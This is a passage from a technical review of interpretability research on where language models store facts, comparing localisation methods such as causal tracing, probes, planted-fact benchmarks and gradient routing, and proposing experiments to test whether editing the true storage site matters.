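One remedy is to hold later components at the values they had in the intact run, so that they cannot respond. In ROME's case, freezing everything downstream would make every MLP layer at "Tower" look useless, because an MLP there can affect the answer only through attention. A researcher can instead freeze only the later MLPs at the subject's tokens and let attention carry the change forward. Another option is to remove the suspected layer together with its likely backups and compare the result with that of removing the backups alone.

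The kind of compensation also matters, because a late MLP can compensate by suppressing the top word less, without containing anything about the Eiffel Tower. But if a different MLP starts supplying "Paris" at "Tower", the model has a second source for the fact. McGrath and colleagues intervened on layer outputs at the last word, so we can't assume their 70% figure applies to the weights that ROME edits at the subject. Their results do show that a small ablation effect is poor evidence that the ablated component lacks the fact.

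### Erasure that survives rephrasing and retraining

A model that has lost a fact should fail to state it in any format, and training the model on other facts should not easily restore it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* used both standards to compare edit locations, and it provides the main evidence that knowing where a fact is stored can help with editing it.

The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or football. To find where the models look up an athlete's sport, Guo, Syed and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the fact-lookup stage. They compared these MLPs with components chosen for their effect on the output, using either causal tracing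 or attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching.

The table shows what happened when they trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball. Lower is better in both columns.

| Weights updated | Still answers "basketball", original prompt | Still answers "basketball", multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
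| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The edit guided by attribution patching looked perfect on the original prompt but failed on multiple choice, as one would expect if it changed how the model outputs the answer but left the sport available. The fact-lookup edit carried over to multiple choice.

Several facts weaken the comparison with causal tracing, though. Updating the whole model, without localisation, reached 19.6%. Edits to random components failed even on the original prompt, so their multiple-choice score is little evidence about location. Those edits also used learning rates tuned for causal tracing. Every basketball player was in the set to be forgotten, so a model could score perfectly by never outputting "basketball". Guessing among the four sports offered would give 25%, well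 above 11%.

In another task, which avoids the last problem, the models had to learn a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports. Fact-lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where models edited this way chose the new sport at least 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other methods.

Guo, Syed and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing regained as much as 63% accuracy on the athletes left out of the retraining, compared with about 20% for models edited at the fact-lookup stage. However, in an appendix they describe editing random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model as "competitive" with fact lookup on this test. So causal tracing did badly, but the fact-lookup stage did not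 clearly do better than sites chosen without any theory. On CounterFact, the models regained no more than 7% with any method, which is too little to compare the methods.

After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Probe accuracy was lowest after fact-lookup edits. This is partly because the causal-tracing edits in Gemma-7B mostly targeted late MLPs, and editing a late layer can't change activations in earlier ones.

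The order of the layers may also explain some of the robustness. An early edit changes the input to every later component, including those the model uses to answer multiple-choice questions. This would happen even if the edited layers only helped to recognise the athlete's name. The result is good evidence that late, output-focused sites are the wrong place to remove a fact. It is weaker evidence that a band of early MLPs stores the fact, and it doesn't single out one layer.

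Later results are mixed. Lee and colleagues planted facts in known weights and found that updating other weights removed them about as well as updating the weights that held them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also planted information in known weights, but found that erasing it from those weights worked well and held up against later attempts to recover it.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that erasure methods aimed at MLPs miss what token embeddings contain, which the comparison above didn't isolate. They split embeddings into shared directions, picked those tied to a concept such as Harry Potter, and subtracted them from the embeddings of the concept's tokens. After Llama-3.1-8B was retrained on text about the concept, accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, but reached only 35% when the embedding edit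 was combined with an MLP edit. Guessing would give 25%.

Arbitrary damage to the same embeddings lowered accuracy much less. Used alone, the targeted edit left accuracy on the concept at 45.8%. Replacing each token's embedding with the average embedding left it at 69.6%, and adding noise left it at 76.9%. The embedding of a rare word like "Hogwarts" evidently carries some information about its topic, so the embedding of "Eiffel" is a serious alternative to layer 18 as a source of "Paris", or at least of "France". But these edits target whole concepts, and the model also uses a word's embedding to recognise the word, so losing the ability to recognise a name would look much like losing the facts attached to it.

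### The route from name to answer

A full account of recall would describe what each stage receives, what it adds and how the next stage uses the result. Such an account is less likely to fit the evidence by accident than a single edit is to succeed by accident, because the claims about each stage imply predictions about the next.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes an account of how models recall facts that resembles ROME's. Early MLPs add the subject's attributes to its representation, and later attention extracts one of them once information about the relation has reached the end of the prompt. But Geva and colleagues also found that the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so part of a fact may be stored in attention, outside the MLP weights that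 ROME edits.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* applied this scheme to CounterFact using path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and leaves other routes alone. Guo, Syed and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They first found the heads and MLPs that affect it directly, then found the MLPs whose effect passes through those components and treated them as the lookup stage. This rules out MLPs that influence the answer only at the last step, but it still relies on a prior belief about what MLPs do. In the sports task, some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how well probes could read the sport. The researchers left these heads out, citing earlier findings that MLPs do most of the enrichment.

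*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that several separate mechanisms add up to the right answer, and that each may be too weak to produce it alone. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and raise the scores of many of its attributes, whether or not the question asks for them. Others respond mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers of the right kind. For the Eiffel Tower, the first group might raise "Paris", "iron" and "France", and the second might raise "Paris", "Rome" and "London". The model answers "Paris" because both groups raise it. Removing either group could lose the answer, even though only the first depends on anything specific to the tower.

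Researchers studying "knowledge circuits" look for a small network of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces a factual answer when most other connections are switched off. Finding one shows that the network is enough under those conditions, but the intact model may also rely on other components.

The lookup remains the least understood step. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain it neuron by neuron, using athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B. They divided the process into joining the parts of the name, looking up the sport and extracting it, but largely failed to explain how neurons in the early MLPs turn a name into a sport. They did find evidence against a simple account in which individual neurons detect a full name and output the sport in one step.

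They suggest that because nothing about a name determines which sport the athlete plays, a network that memorises the pairs may pass through intermediate states that people can't interpret. The failure weakens the claim that facts are stored as key–value entries, since nobody could identify such an entry for a given athlete even in layers that seemed to do the lookup. It isn't evidence that the facts are stored elsewhere.

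### Reading the weights before an edit

A researcher who can say what a set of weights does before editing them has better evidence than one who only reports that an edit worked. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) partly does this. Its method, PISCES, uses a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to break each MLP output vector into features, and marks the vectors that strongly express a concept. It then removes those features and puts the edited vectors back. Because PISCES chooses where to edit by interpreting the weights, a failed erasure would be evidence against that interpretation. But the features are learned from activations, and a vector can express a concept without the model using it for a particular answer.

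In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted weights by how much the model's average error depends on them. Curvature means how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Average curvature is low for a direction that matters a great deal for one prompt in 10,000 and high for one that matters a little for every prompt. Memorised material should therefore depend more on low-curvature directions.

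To find the directions, they collected two covariance matrices for each weight matrix $W$. One, $A$, describes its inputs, and the other, $G$, describes the gradients at its output. With $v_j$ and $u_i$ as the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, the matrix splits into rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^T W v_j)\, u_i v_j^T$$

The estimated curvature of each piece is the product of the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_i \mu_j$. In OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature pieces from the matrices that feed the MLP neurons in layers 23 to 25. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

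| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The contrast between the two kinds of factual question makes a general loss of language ability an unlikely explanation for the damage. The damage also varied with how common a fact was. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives, among the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%, while some common relations hardly changed. Before the edit, activations from the tasks it later damaged interacted more strongly with the low-curvature directions. This provides a way to predict damage from the weights, but only for whole tasks, not single facts.

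The edit doesn't show that layers 23 to 25 store the facts. These layers come well after the early MLPs where the sports studies place the lookup, so the edit may have damaged extraction instead. Merullo and colleagues also chose these layers by testing which edits best suppressed memorised text. In addition, ROME edits would tend to read from low-curvature directions wherever the original facts were stored. For a down-projection, $A$ is the same kind of matrix as ROME's $C$, and the inverse of $C$ steers the update towards such directions.

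In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to break a whole model into working parts. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to. A piece has the same form as a ROME update, but the method finds it in the trained weights without being given a target answer.

The method looks for pieces that the model needs on as few inputs as possible. It also trains the split so that switching off the pieces unneeded on a given input, partly or fully and in any combination, doesn't change the output. Some of these combinations come from an adversarial search for the most damaging ones. This guards against mistaking two pieces that cancel each other for unneeded ones, since removing both may leave the output unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it.

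A four-layer model with 67 million parameters used about 10,000 pieces, of which a typical token needed 205. For a mathematical expression with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing one piece cut this to 15.8%, removing another cut it to 24.3%, and removing both left 4.6%. The removal was fairly specific, since the model still predicted a closing symbol but favoured the wrong ones.

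The same example shows that a small sufficient set can be misleading. Fourteen pieces predicted the bracket correctly when all the others were off, but failed when an adversary could switch some of the others partly on. A set that still predicted it correctly against such an adversary contained 158 pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found pieces in the layer-2 down-projection that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They manually replaced one piece's writing direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, and the edit worked as predicted. This supports their account of what the piece reads, but it gives little evidence about what the piece originally wrote, since they replaced its writing direction.

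Conventional low-rank fine-tuning with 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case. The split is only partly robust. Removing supposedly unneeded pieces changed the model's predictions moderately with 20 steps of adversarial search (a divergence of 0.83), but the divergence reached 40.2 with 320 steps. Their case studies concern pronouns, brackets and emoticons, and the method did not split the embeddings. For the Eiffel Tower, the corresponding evidence would be a piece that responds to the tower's key and produces an output that later layers use as "Paris", found before anyone tries to make the model say "Rome".

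### A protocol for one fact at one layer

Suppose a researcher suspects that the layer-18 down-projection stores the Eiffel Tower's location, and the model can also answer multiple-choice questions. At least three other explanations are possible: a different layer or the embedding of "Eiffel" could store the fact, layers 13 to 22 could store it jointly, or an earlier layer could supply the city and layer 18 could only convert it into a form that later attention layers can use.

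Before intervening, the researcher chooses the prompts, the candidate storage locations to compare, and the size of effect that will count as evidence. The prompts should cover several wordings and formats, other landmarks in Paris, and other facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its height and designer. Invented names are a useful control. If the model also places a made-up "Duvalier Tower" in Paris, some of its confidence comes from guessing based on a French-sounding name, which doesn't require a stored fact.

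The researcher next makes measurements that don't involve a trained target. Probes trained on other landmarks show where the city first becomes readable at "Tower". Replacing layer 18's output with the output it naturally produces for the Colosseum shows whether that output moves the answer towards "Rome". The rank-one removal described earlier shows whether the model depends on the layer, and the researcher runs it both with later MLPs' outputs free to change and with them frozen. The researcher runs the same tests, with the same budget, on every rival location.

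| Measurement | Layer 18 stores the fact | Another layer stores it | Layers 13–22 share it | Layer 18 relays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City becomes readable | At layer 18 | At the other layer | Gradually | Before layer 18 |
| Colosseum's output at layer 18 | Large shift to "Rome" | Little change | Small shift | Large shift to "Rome" |
| Layer 18's contribution removed, later MLPs frozen | "Paris" lost | Little change | Small drop | "Paris" lost |
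| Rival source removed | "Paris" survives | "Paris" lost | "Paris" lost if enough layers go | "Paris" lost |
| ROME edit at layer 18 | Succeeds | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row is included for comparison, and its entries differ little between the columns. The test in the fourth row needs a check, because the model may need an early layer just to recognise the tower's name. If the model loses "Paris" when that layer is removed, this is evidence against storage in layer 18 only if the model can still answer other questions about the tower.

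If removing layer 18's contribution stops the model answering "Paris", the next step is the equivalent of a permanent lesion. The researcher keeps the contribution removed and retrains the other layers on text about landmarks in many cities, but not the Eiffel Tower. The text covers many cities so that the model can't learn to give one answer for every landmark. When Guo, Syed and colleagues retrained models on half the players of a single sport, the models got the other half right simply by giving the same answer. For the same reason, the return of "Paris" is evidence against storage in layer 18 only if the model doesn't also give that answer for invented towers.

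Several results would count against storage at layer 18. A probe might read the city just as well before the layer as after it. Removal might do no more damage there than at most other layers, even with later MLPs frozen. The layer's natural output for the Colosseum might not change the answer, even though a trained vector changes it easily. Or "Paris" might return after the retraining. No single result is decisive, because a probe can miss information and freezing can block a route the model normally uses, but two or three together would be hard to explain if the fact were stored there.

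When a fact is stored across several layers, researchers need to test groups of layers together. If ten layers each add 1 unit to the score for "Paris" and "Rome" has 6 units from elsewhere, "Paris" leads by 4. Removing any one layer still leaves "Paris" ahead by 3, which would wrongly suggest that none of the layers matters much. Removing any five puts "Rome" ahead by 1.

One way to divide the credit is to remove the layers one after another in every possible order and average the extra drop that each one causes:

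$$\phi_l = \text{average over orders of}\ \big[D(S_l \cup \{l\}) - D(S_l)\big]$$

Here $S_l$ is the set of layers removed before layer $l$, and $D$ is the fall in the lead of "Paris" after removing a set. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the example, each layer gets a tenth of the total. The average also accounts for backup copies. If two layers hold full copies and either is enough, the first one removed causes no fall and the second causes all of it, so each gets half on average. For ten layers there are only 1,024 sets to test.

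If layer 18 accounted for a tenth of the effect, it would play a part in recalling the fact but would not store the fact by itself. The researcher should then name layers 13 to 22 as the location, provided that removing them impairs recall of the fact more than removing other blocks of ten layers.

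## Models in which the storage place is known

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores the Eiffel Tower's location, so researchers can't check a localisation method's answer against the truth. Comparing it with a second method's answer shows only whether the two methods agree, as Boglioni and colleagues point out. Scientists usually calibrate an instrument on samples whose properties they already know, and researchers can make such samples for localisation methods in three ways. They can write information into chosen weights of a finished model, control where a model learns something during training, or train a small model on facts simple enough that they can analyse how it stores them.

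### Writing a sentence into chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a benchmark called INJ, for injection. They took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model could recite the sentence. All other weights stayed frozen, so anything the model learned from the sentence had to be in the chosen weights.

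They then used five methods to guess which neurons they had trained. One ranks neurons by their activation, one switches neurons off one at a time, and one is integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a mask over all the neurons at once, which switches off as many as possible while the model can still recite the sentence.

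All five methods did far better than chance. When Chang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the neurons and let each method select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of the four models. Random selection would find 0.5% of them. The search for knowledge neurons therefore does provide information about location, at least when a sentence is stored in a small set of neurons. Some of the misses may not be errors, because not every trained neuron necessarily helps produce the sentence.

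### Deleting sentences the model already knew

In a second benchmark, DEL, Chang and colleagues used passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, including addresses, poems and Bible verses. No one knows where the models store these passages, so DEL instead removes the selected neurons by setting them to zero. It then measures how much less accurately the model recites the target passage and other memorised passages. The table shows these losses, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons.

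| Model | Hard Concrete: target | Hard Concrete: others | Integrated gradients: target | Integrated gradients: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 57.1 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.2 | 10.5 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 57.7 | 14.7 | 32.3 | 4.9 |

Removing random neurons lowered scores by at most half a point. Both methods therefore find neurons that matter for the passage, but these neurons are not specific to it, and the method that erases more of the target also does more damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one address often impaired recall of other addresses, and the same kind of interference occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete fails to separate related passages, or the model uses the same neurons for several of them. DEL can't distinguish between these explanations. INJ can't either, because it writes only one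 sentence into each copy of a model.

Memorised passages also seem to be spread over many layers. Chang and colleagues removed about 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL, either all from one layer or spread over 47 layers. Spreading the removal erased more of the target passage than removing them all from any single layer except the first, where removal also badly damaged other passages.

Neither benchmark covers facts in the sense of this debate. Reciting a paragraph is different from answering a reworded question, and *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a study of how models memorise text, describes verbatim memory as spread over many triggers, unlike knowledge of a single fact. The benchmarks also calibrate methods for locating stored text, and neither tests whether an editor can rewrite the injected sentence through neurons that did not help store it.

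### Confining what a model learns

The second approach controls storage while the model is learning. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let each piece of training data update only a region chosen for it. If $a$ is a layer's activation vector and $m$ a mask of ones and zeros, they replace $a$ with

$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{sg}(a)$$

where $\text{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but stops gradients from passing back through it. The model computes the same output as before, but the learning signal travels only through the entries where the mask is one.

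In a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a 32-number code, Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the second half produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half contained little information about those digits.

The results for language models were less clear. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's average loss by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the region also held much that the model needed for other text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on web text and retrained it on two biology documents. The remaining increases were 0.18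 on biology and 0.03 on web text, which correspond to rises in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The region had held something specific to biology, but most of the initial damage was general or easy to repair.

The region can also hold more than the researcher routed there. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same entry without being routed. This effect, which they call absorption, is useful for removing a dangerous topic, but it makes the region a less exact standard for locating a single fact.

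Information can also leak the other way. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a successor method, notes that masking activation gradients doesn't block updates to down-projections. The gradient for a down-projection $W$ with input $k$ is $gk^T$, where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output, so stopping the gradient that flows back into an entry $k_j$ leaves the update to column $j$ of $W$ intact. This leak is in the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. The successor method masks the weight gradients instead, and it trains the rest of the model to work with the confined region switched off.

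Gradient masking alone can't move knowledge that is already in a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to shift hazardous knowledge from a pretrained model into added components that a developer can remove. With masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, after the researchers removed those components. Adding a mechanism that directs relevant inputs to the new components lowered the score only slightly, to 65.9%. Adding instead a mechanism that pushes the original weights to forget gave 70.2%. Adding both left the least hazardous knowledge in the model.

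In these experiments, researchers delete the chosen region and observe the effect. For the results to be evidence about the storage claim, they would also have to find the best edit for other regions of the same size.

### Small models trained on synthetic facts

A small model is easier to analyse, but its architecture alone doesn't determine where it stores facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats attention and MLP weights as associative memories. Attention and the MLP both add their output to the residual stream, so if attention contributes $\lambda v$ and the MLP contributes $(1 - \lambda)v$, the sum is $v$ for every $\lambda$. The model therefore gives the same answer whether the fact is in attention, in the MLP or split between them.

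One way to know where a model stores facts is to build the memory by hand. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describe MLPs made to hold a given list of facts and one-layer transformers that learn to use those MLPs. In the second paper, the facts link books to authors, and the MLP stays frozen while the rest of the transformer trains. To edit the facts, the researchers swap in an MLP that holds a revised list. When they changed 10% of the facts this way, the combined score for rewriting, paraphrases and unedited facts was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME.

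A failed edit is poor evidence that the edit was made in the wrong place. A one-layer transformer has only one MLP, so AlphaEdit was presumably changing the right component, but it still did badly. With an MLP built by a different rule, the best conventional method scored 0.847. The location was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the MLP encodes its facts or how well each method suits that encoding.

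In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on facts without specifying how it should store them. They arranged 2,048 numbered entities in three different circles, and each fact stated a relation such as which entity is two places clockwise from entity 5 in the first circle. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle, and its internal vectors for the entities formed rings.

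Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to move an entity's neighbour to the wrong place. Edits that were off by one place lowered accuracy on the model's other facts by less than 2 percentage points, while those off by two lowered it by about 67. The edits distorted the rings, an effect the paper calls representation shattering, and larger errors distorted them more. MEMIT and two later methods did less damage but showed the same pattern. So even when the edited layer is the same, how much an edit disturbs other facts can depend on how far the new answer is from the old one.

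The experiment provides only limited evidence about where the facts are stored. Nishi and colleagues edited only the first MLP, because causal tracing at the last subject token gave it a higher score than the second. But the second MLP is in the last layer, where its output at the subject token cannot affect predictions made at later tokens, so its score would be low wherever the facts were stored. They also report that prompts with the same answer had similar keys in the first MLP, which they take as support for the key–value picture. It could equally mean that the model had partly computed the answer before the down-projection, the matrix ROME changes.

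### Editing at the true site and elsewhere

Two studies have compared editing the true site with editing other places as ways to erase facts. Lee and colleagues found that changing the neurons that had learned the facts worked no better than changing an equal number of other neurons. Boglioni and colleagues concluded that the true site matters, but the two results conflict less than they appear to.

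Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with profiles of invented people. Training on each of six groups of profiles could update only that group's own random 5% of most of the model's weights, while training on ordinary text could update all of them. Including ordinary text addresses a weakness they see in INJ, which trains the chosen weights without any general language modelling. They then tried to remove three of the groups and measured precision as the probability that a weight from the true site had a higher change score than a weight from elsewhere. A precision of 0.5 means the changes were unrelated to the site.

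SimNPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, stopped the smaller model from giving email addresses almost as well as a method confined to the weights that had learned them. Yet SimNPO's changes hardly favoured those weights, with a precision of 0.515 compared with 0.915 for the confined method. This result agrees with Lee and colleagues.

The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's data and asked for the removed details up to 200 times. The confined method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Running the confined method on a random 15% of the weights would do so. Lee and colleagues made that kind of matched comparison but did not report a retraining attack. The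 evidence so far suggests that edits almost anywhere in the weights can appear to erase a fact, but it doesn't establish whether lasting erasure requires editing the place where the fact is stored.

Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment for ROME's task, replacing one answer with another. The researcher would take a model with a few dozen layers and teach it invented facts, such as that the Veldran Tower is in Oslo. For each fact, they would pick a layer $A$ and train only its MLP down-projection on varied wordings. The fact's location would then be certain, because putting back that matrix's old weights would exactly restore the original model, which didn't know the fact. The researcher would then try to change the tower's location to Lima in the model's answers by editing each layer $B$ in turn, starting each time from the same model trained on the Oslo fact. Every edit would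 have the same rank and the same limit on its size, and the method would be tuned for each layer on separate facts.

Repeating this for many planting layers gives a score $S_{AB}$ for each pair, which one can fit with

$$S_{AB} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \gamma\,[A = B]$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_A$ accounts for facts being harder to change when planted in certain layers, and $\beta_B$ accounts for some layers being easier to edit regardless of what they store. The last bracket is 1 when the edit hits the planted layer and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures how much editing the planted layer improves the score. If edits at layer 10 score 0.95 wherever the fact is planted, $\gamma$ is zero and their success is not evidence of where the fact is stored.

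The algebra of rank-one updates suggests that $\gamma$ will be small for rewriting under a generous budget. It may be larger under a tight budget, because an edit at the planted layer can cancel the old answer, while an edit elsewhere has to outweigh it. Edits below the planted layer should be reported separately, since they change the vectors that reach it and could stop the planted key from matching. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the experiment needs roughly $16 \times 0.2^2 / 0.05^2 = 256$ facts in each of two independent groups to detect a difference of 0.05.

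### Whether planted facts resemble natural ones

The main objection is that a planted fact may be much more compact than one a model picked up from thousands of documents. Some evidence supports this. The methods in INJ identified a higher share of the trained neurons when the sentence was stored in fewer of them, whereas the naturally memorised passages in DEL seemed to involve many layers. Boglioni and colleagues themselves say that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised. Planted facts may also be less entangled with other knowledge, and *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* found that unlearning does less damage when knowledge is less entangled. Tests on planted facts therefore probably understate the side effects to expect with naturally learned ones.

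A finding that edits work best at the true site of a planted fact may not carry over to natural facts, which may have no small storage site. It is harder to dismiss a finding that edits elsewhere work just as well, because compact storage should have favored the true site. However, a fact planted in one layer may have no backup and only a weak effect on the answer, which would make it easy to override from anywhere. Lee and colleagues' facts were also scattered over a tenth of the MLP neurons, so they were confined but not as compact as a fact stored in a single layer.

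There is also some evidence that results from planted sentences carry over to natural ones. INJ, which uses planted sentences, and DEL, which uses natural ones, ranked the five localisation methods in the same order. This supports using planted sentences to choose between localisation methods, but it doesn't show that edits behave alike in the two cases.

Researchers could test the objection by varying how compact the planted facts are, with some in one layer, some in ten and some spread across the whole network. They could match the planted facts to natural ones by the probability of the answer and by how much noise it takes to make the model lose the answer. If $\gamma$ shrinks as the facts spread out, results from single-layer planting would overstate how much location matters for natural facts. If $\gamma$ is near zero even for facts in a single layer, compactness can't be what makes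 edits succeed elsewhere.
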